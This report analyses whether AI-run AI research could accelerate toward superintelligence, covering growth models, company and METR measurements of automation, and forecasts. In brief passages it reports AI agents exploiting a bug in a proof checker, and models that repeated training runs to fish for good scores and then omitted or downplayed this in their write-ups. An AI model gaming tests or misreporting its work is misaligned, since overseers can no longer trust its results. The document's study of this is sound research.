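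Programs took around ten years to improve from just below expert level to expert level at diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. The correct answer in these tests is usually the pooled opinion of several specialists. A program can therefore score higher than any one specialist, but it would be marked wrong for noticing something they had all missed.

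Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it could stall progress or even reverse it. AI systems under strong pressure to score well also find flaws in the test, as the agents that exploited a bug in a proof checker did. The researchers suggest replacing human judges with competition between AI systems, which is how chess programs get their ratings now that no person can challenge them. They also suggest having one AI set problems for another, or measuring how far a system can compress data, since it has to find the patterns in data to compress it well. None of these is yet a practical test of general ability. Their own standard for superintelligence compares a system with ten years of work by a huge group of experts, which is too expensive to apply. A superintelligence might therefore exist for some time before anyone could be sure of it.

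The problem is less serious where real-world results show whether an answer is right. A bridge stands or falls regardless of what its engineers thought of the design. This kind of feedback is not limited by human ability, but it can be slow and expensive.

### Whether groups of AIs outperform their members

Even if individual AIs leveled off near human ability, a large group of them might go further, though there is little direct evidence about how much further. Genewein and colleagues argue that groups could become superintelligent, but they don't measure how ability grows with group size, and they list doing so among the main open problems. They also don't know when using the same computing power for a single larger model would work better.

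Simple arithmetic suggests that whether a group of agents outperforms its members depends on whether their answers can be checked. If fifty agents each have an independent 10% chance of solving a problem, at least one will solve it more than 99% of the time. If a computer can recognise the solution, the group is far better than any member. But if 101 agents vote independently on a yes-or-no question that nobody can check, and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, which is much worse than a single agent.

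Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so fifty of them may be little better than five.

A fair test would give a single agent as much computing power as the whole group. Today's models soon stop improving when they get more time to think about one problem, so groups have some room to do better with the same computing power. The studies that Genewein and colleagues cite examine how groups finish faster but use more computing in total, and how this trade-off depends on how the group is organised and how easily the work divides.

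## Whether AI-run research would speed itself up: the mathematics

Human ability may be far below the limits of intelligence, but that doesn't show how quickly AI could surpass it. Once AI systems do AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and progress would accelerate. But progress would slow if the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than the number of AI systems looking for them. Economists and computer scientists have used a few fairly simple equations to try to work out which is more likely.

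### Growth that feeds on itself

The simplest model has a single equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, r, determines how much each rise in capability speeds up the next. If r is 0, capability doesn't affect the pace, so A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the pace, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get bigger but the percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. This is the hyperbolic growth in Bostrom's model.

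Toby Ord isn't sure that anyone working on these models expects a real AI to reach infinity. The date when the equation reaches infinity is better understood as the latest time by which some factor missing from the equation must take effect.

The exponent also determines how the doubling time changes. Each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times as long if r is 1.2. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5, and infinitely many doublings take just under four years in total. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and A never reaches infinity. The table assumes a first doubling of six months in every case.

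| Growth exponent | Time for A to grow a thousandfold | Time for A to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 years | 50 years |
| 1.0 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |

After one year, A would have grown 3.7-fold, fourfold or 4.5-fold, so early data would barely distinguish the three cases.

### Where the exponent comes from

Several recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces progress:

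dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers repeating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.6 times as fast if λ is 0.7. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A lowers A's percentage growth rate by about 29%.

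With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, which is below 1 if ideas get any harder to find. Progress can then stay exponential only if the number of researchers keeps growing, as it did in the chip research that Bloom and colleagues measured.

AI changes this because better algorithms also supply more researchers. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. So if C is the computing power available for research, L = C × A, and substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

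dA/dt = k × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this reduces to the simple model, with growth exponent r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers from each improvement more than make up for the extra difficulty of the next. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2.

Some papers use r for a different quantity, λ/β. Like the growth exponent, this ratio passes 1 exactly when λ passes β, but the two aren't the same quantity. In the example just given, λ/β is 1.4. Using that as the growth exponent would give about two years until A reaches infinity, instead of four.

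Ord recounts an earlier, more extreme model from 1985, in which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI doing the research that keeps Moore's law going, so that each doubling of chip speed would halve the time to the next. This leads to the same sum as in Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. If the first doubling took two years, chip speed would become infinite after four.

Solomonoff's model has a growth exponent of 2 because it assumes no duplicated effort (λ = 1) and no rise in difficulty (β = 0). Rising difficulty alone would make little difference. In the history of chips, each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. That would lower the exponent to 1.8, and the model would reach infinity after 4.7 years instead of 4. As with Yudkowsky's version, a bigger problem for the model is the time it takes to build chip factories.

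### Estimates from past progress

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but researchers can estimate their ratio from past growth. In Jones's equation, algorithmic efficiency, A, grows at a steady percentage rate only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of A. So if progress has been steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort.

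Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the two rates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) and found that AI software had probably improved faster than the effort behind it grew, which would put λ/β above 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use a value of exactly 1 because they assume that efficiency and effort have both tripled each year.

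Both growth rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training in small runs, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If effort tripled each year, λ/β could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.1. Effort combines staff, whose numbers grew two- to threefold a year at the leading companies, and computing power, which grew about 3.3-fold.

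That range includes both acceleration and slowdown. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software improvements alone would sustain an acceleration at about 50%. Its estimates are higher for improvements in chip technology (65%) and for the production of more chips (80%), and higher still for all three together. But the two feedback loops that involve chips should take longer to complete, because chips are physical goods.

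Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model these loops together with an economic one, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. According to their column on the results, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, AI would need to take over only 13% of tasks in every part of the economy for growth to become explosive. Automating a task in hardware research would contribute about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods.

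The 13% figure depends on a generous assumption, built into the Cobb–Douglas formula, that abundance in one task can always compensate for scarcity in another. Suppose machines did 13% of the tasks and people did the rest. A millionfold increase in machine labour would raise output sixfold, and another millionfold increase would raise it sixfold again, without limit. In reality, goods would pile up in factories if people still had to deliver them all by hand. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important, but argue that automation could overcome them if it spread to new tasks quickly enough. They also point out that if growth only just passed the threshold, it could take many decades to become dramatic.

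### Whether experiments hold research back

The formula L = C × A covers only the thinking in research, but AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used 10%. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers and no extra chips, most of them might be left waiting to run experiments. Or the researchers might make up for the shortage by designing smaller and better experiments.

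In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing at leading AI companies to estimate how easily one can replace the other. Their two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. In the first, labour and computing are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. In the second, which accounts for how large the leading models have become, labour and computing are strong complements, so more researchers would achieve little without more chips.

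The two versions differ in what counts as an experiment. A given amount of computing has become much cheaper, so if useful experiments stay the same size, each one costs less every year. But if researchers can only learn about a leading model by testing something nearly as large, the cost of a useful experiment has risen as models have grown. The same spending records therefore lead to very different conclusions about whether companies could manage with fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. A cheap way to learn more, they suggest, would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

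Training raises a similar problem, because many of the best algorithms show their full value only in very large runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality, A. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing unless more chips raise T. They also suggest that companies may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were expanding and had no reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong reason to seek algorithms that improve smaller runs.

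Coordination could also limit AI researchers. If λ is 0.7, Jones's equation implies that a million times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, whatever tools they had. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test one change before they can work out the next. Many computing experiments also consist of steps that have to run in order, so adding chips allows more experiments at once but doesn't shorten any of them.

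Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools for dividing and combining work raise this limit, and the outcome depends on how quickly they do so:

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual model still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
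- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

AI agents should be much easier to coordinate than human researchers, but Trammell expects this to produce one large jump rather than remove the limit. Researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit rises. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate work.

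### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that more efficient AI simply means more researchers. They ask how much more productive research becomes as models get better, whatever the reason. Their condition for acceleration multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

The return to research is λ/β, which they take to be about 1. If the product is above 1, AI progress speeds up even if the company adds no staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it doesn't require AI to do all the research.

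They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method of combining many tests into one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If the return is 1, a 4.5-point gain must roughly double research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself, or about 15% more effort per point.

The real figure has probably been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with its coding agent in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff have since estimated that AI makes them about four times as productive. If AI gave no gain in February 2025, that would be an improvement of 9% per point, whereas reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold improvement over the 16 points. Even 9% may be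 too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. But 9% is an average, and the effect of each point seems to be growing.

The conclusion also depends on the return to research. If algorithms improved tenfold a year rather than threefold and the other numbers stayed the same, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The 9% figure would then be high enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In a note for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, two of the economists, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

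Even if the condition holds at first, it may not last. Suppose a training process has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part a hundred times as efficient would make the whole process only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part and progress then stalls until AI can work on the rest.

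Some evidence suggests that AI research agents run out of ideas in this way. Cunningham and colleagues report an experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run on one small model, so it's weak evidence about what better agents would do at a large company.

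### Generation time

The equations so far assume that AI improves continuously and that each gain is used at once. In practice, AI researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and including it in the equations changes the results considerably.

In the simple equation with r = 2, if A starts at 1 and each round takes six months, continuous improvement takes A to infinity at the end of the first six months. If each system has to be finished before it can contribute, A has only doubled by then. It goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after two and a half years, about 3.3 million. A still grows faster than any exponential, but it never reaches infinity, because it gains a finite amount in each of a finite number of rounds.

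From this Ord derives what he calls the singularity theorem. Capability reaches infinity on a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite length of time.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite amount.

If the first round takes a year, the second a quarter of a year, the third a ninth and so on, infinitely many rounds take only about 1.64 years. Capability then becomes infinite within that time, even if each round adds only one point. But if the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time has no upper limit, and capability never becomes infinite in a finite time, even if every round multiplies it by a trillion.

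The theorem rules out infinite growth if rounds have a minimum length, and real rounds almost certainly do. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and improving the first stage of training takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model within seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

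A minimum also changes the earlier example with a growth exponent of 1.2. Suppose each round doubles A, the first takes six months, and none can take less than one month. The rounds reach that minimum after 13 doublings, a little over three years from the start, and A then doubles every month. By the date when A became infinite in the original model, it would have grown about a millionfold.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at its usual rate. As AI takes over more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and the growth rate rises, making growth faster than exponential. When rounds can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at the speed of machines. Finally, capability approaches some limit and levels off. The limit could come from the hardware, the training data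 or the type of algorithm, and it could be well below the highest intelligence possible.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result about delay with a different model. He calculates a reproduction number for improvements in AI, like the one epidemiologists calculate for infections. It equals the part of an improvement's boost to research that carries over to the next system, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, but by at most that factor per cycle, however much money or computing power a company adds. If the number were 1.5 and a cycle took six months, the effects could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year.

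A company can therefore make rapid progress with a reproduction number below 1 by spending more. The number can also be above 1 for the whole industry even when it is below 1 for every company, because companies learn from each other. This makes an explosion hard to recognise from one company's results.

Measuring the returns to research would not settle the matter either. Ord points out that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out infinite growth, because that depends on everything that happens later, including whether rounds keep getting shorter. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold can show whether progress would accelerate now, but not how long the acceleration would last.

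### Whether any of this leads past human ability

Superintelligence doesn't require a growth exponent above 1. Suppose again that superintelligence takes 100,000 times as much effective compute as AGI, and that the first doubling takes six months. AI would reach it in about three and a half years with a growth exponent of 1.2, and in about 30 years with 0.8. Self-improvement could also speed up progress without changing the shape of the curve. As Ord notes, if it made everything happen ten times as fast, AI would go through a decade of ordinary progress every year.

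An explosion could end partway between AGI and superintelligence, and AI could still become superintelligent. Burtsev uses an illustrative scale on which today's AI is at 0, AGI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8 and the limit of current methods at 1. Progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit. If the boost from AI to research were 5 on his scale, a number chosen only for this example, the reproduction number would start at 2.5 and fall below 1 at 0.6, soon after AGI. AI would keep improving after that, and if the delay between cycles is ignored, progress at 0.8 would still be about twice as fast as at the start. But if the limit of current methods were at 0.7, AI would never reach superintelligence without a new method, even if its growth had been explosive at first.

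A greater difficulty is that A usually stands for efficiency, and a more efficient AI isn't necessarily more intelligent. In the model that gives r = 1 + λ − β, each AI researcher stays as good as a human one and only gets cheaper to run. Ord calls this a labour explosion. It could lead to superintelligence if enough copies working together amounted to a superintelligence, or if they invented a better kind of AI, but the equation includes neither step. He regards the model as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so if that brought faster progress.

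Some measures can even reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time an AI works before making a mistake. If the AI becomes perfectly reliable at a set of routine office tasks, this time becomes infinite, but the AI may still be unable to learn a new job or have an original idea.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could keep getting better at making training runs cheaper, a task whose results a computer can measure, while its judgement in politics or business improved slowly for lack of good data. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It could still become broad if, for example, the AI researchers discovered how to build a system that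 learns from a few examples while people are using it, since such a system could acquire much of the missing judgement.

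## How far AI already does AI research, and what forecasters expect

The equations for AI-run research leave open how much today's systems speed it up. In 2026, AI companies published detailed figures on this, and outside groups ran their own tests. The companies' figures look more dramatic, largely because many count how much work AI does, while most of the outside tests check whether the work succeeds.

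### What Anthropic has measured

The fullest company account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Both figures had risen again by the autumn. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which draws on a securities filing, puts daily code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the company counted code the same way both times, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. Nothing else suggests that research became five times as fast, so code per engineer is a poor measure of research progress. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the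 gain in productivity.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same engineering test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that real training runs would not speed up by anything like 52 times, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. The comparison with a person is more informative, and Claude is now far ahead on this kind of task.

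Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test is therefore decent evidence that Claude's judgement is improving, but no evidence that it is better than a researcher's.

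In one experiment, Claude agents ran a project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, while the agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

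Anthropic came closest to measuring automation directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if the ratings are accurate, Claude's share of the progress could be smaller than its share of the work, because people may hand over the easiest projects first.

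OpenAI has released similar evidence. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly loose instructions. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) nevertheless places both models below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Research tasks set by outsiders

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. A model gets a research problem, designs an experiment, studies the result and designs the next one. The same separate coding agent does the programming for every model. A model that reaches an expert's score with half the experimental computing counts as having twice the expert's "taste". Over eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3 against the best attempts of 24 recruited experts. The leading models' scores have doubled about every three months since December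 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.7 to 5 months.

This result matters because a shortage of computing for experiments is one of the things most likely to slow AI-run research. If the advantage carried over to real projects, a company could get more than twice as much from the same chips. But every task supplies the problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn count choosing a good problem as part of research taste too. They also keep the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which makes the results hard for others to check.

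*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a less structured task, on which the models did worse. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training method, giving each 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. It compared their results with a recent method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that method's gain, but this fell to 15% after correcting for how much Sol's version slowed training. Fable 5 gained almost nothing.

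Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. If people have to check every result for such problems, they lose some of the time that AI saves them. Two newer models, whose training data probably described the human method, did better but still fell short of it, so thinking of the idea was not the only difficulty.

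The test is hard because Epoch AI picked a method already known to work, and most human researchers with the same time and computing power would probably not have invented anything as good. The models' failure shows that they can't yet match a field's successes on demand, but not that they are worse than an ordinary researcher.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the papers graded both attempts and rejected them. Two cases are a very small sample, and researchers may undervalue approaches unlike their own. Still, Epoch AI's test showed much the same pattern.

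The models also do poorly on other tests of judgement. In Anthropic's TASTE (unrelated to TasteVal), models predict which proposal experienced researchers prefer in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. People agree with the answer key about 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored at most 60%, and guessing would score 50%. Epoch AI tried models on its staff's regular work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models of October scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that their successors in November also fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

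Anthropic argues that great new ideas in AI are years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people only chose the directions, each of them could direct far more work than before. That seems right but incomplete. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were given a direction and still got stuck, so research evidently also requires judgement after the question is chosen.

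### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert takes. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should succeed at about half the tasks that take an expert an hour.

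In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, it would reach a working year in about 20 months, around the middle of 2028.

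An error in the present figure would not move that date much. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the calculation. At the present pace, an error of 2.3 times would shift any future milestone by only about four months.

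It matters much more whether the trend means the same thing for long tasks as for short ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Advancing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than advancing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. There is also less evidence on long tasks. For the January 2026 version of its test, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

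Horizons measured in real work are far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from models' test scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. Part of the difference may come from how each company defines a task, but real projects also tend to have vaguer goals than test problems.

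METR's update supports the second explanation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who presented it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), also find that progress in these capabilities is becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

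### Why more output need not mean faster progress

Suppose programming takes four weeks of a ten-week research project. If AI makes the programming 45 times as fast, the project still takes just over six weeks, because the other work takes as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this problem. Its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and they have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue.

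Surveys of researchers also don't establish how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and people are poor judges of their own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that doesn't rely on such judgements. People had eight hours to speed up a training program with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight. This pilot had no group working without AI, and its task had a result that a computer could time.

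The important comparison is between how fast new models improve and how fast they would have improved without AI's help, given the same growth in chips and staff. Nobody can observe the second rate, so the closest substitute is the pace before AI contributed much. The comparison also needs a scale on which every point is an equal step. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no such scale exists, because a small rise in a test score can be a large gain in ability, or the reverse. A claim that models are improving twice as fast therefore applies only to the index used to measure them.

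### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or three times would not surprise it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up.

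The main published evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

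In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic's models may have sped up in late 2025 because they got a later benefit from reinforcement learning that trains models to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained this way, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models show a single jump in pace of similar size. METR agrees that causes other than AI's help probably played a part in late 2025. A further rise in Anthropic's pace would be hard to explain this way, so scores over the next year or so should help decide between the two explanations. The speed-up may also be narrow. Epoch AI finds that the measures on which AI has accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

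Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if METR is right, researchers themselves must be working far more than twice as fast. If computing power grows at its old pace, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for effective compute to double its rate of growth. Improving software takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find, and estimates that researchers would be working about ten times as fast, though this figure is very uncertain.

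Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because people are poor judges of their own speed. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* described even a fourfold speed-up in this sense as very unlikely.

### Forecasts of automated research

Nobody has yet shown that AI can do all of AI research. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR judged that the model probably could not, but called it a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers.

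Some forecasters expect recursive self-improvement soon. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that he saw a 60% chance of it by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz adds that a simple projection of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

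Such projections depend heavily on the choice of curve. A straight line through Anthropic's figures of 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028. An exponential curve through the same two points would already have passed 100%, which is impossible. The last part of the work may also be the slowest to automate, since it probably includes the kind of judgement that models are still bad at.

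Forecasters have recently been too cautious at least as often as too bold. In August 2025, METR wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that AI might match people at months-long research projects in under a decade. On the current trend, AI's time horizon would reach three months of work in a little over a year. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

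Even if AI research were fully automated, superintelligence might not follow quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects automation much sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. The recent speed-up shows that better models add a great deal of research labour, and that the pace of progress could roughly double despite a shortage of chips for experiments. But chips could still become the limit later, and algorithms might not keep improving if companies stopped building larger models. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on a 2025 workshop, describes experts who disagree about how far automation could go and start from different assumptions.

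### Forecasts of AGI and of what follows

Forecasts for AI in general tend to be later. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction. It asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. This is a more demanding standard than AGI, and the forecasts don't cover what would happen afterward.

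The panel's dates are about 20 years later than Todd's, but the two forecasts are for different things. Both could be right if AI took over nearly all research at one company in 2027 and then needed two decades to master every other profession. But people who expect automated research to set off an intelligence explosion can't easily accept the later dates. The panel also answered before METR's inquiry and most of the autumn's results.

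Few surveys have asked how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts how soon after reaching human level machines would greatly surpass people in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar question about when AI would be vastly better than people at all professions (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2018). The median answers were 10% within two years and 50% within thirty, and the second figure rose to 60% in a 2022 round.

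Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely superintelligence was within thirty years of machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That starting point is far beyond AGI in this report's sense, yet the typical researcher still thought superintelligence only somewhat more likely than not. That is well short of "very likely", though the question did not cover later years.

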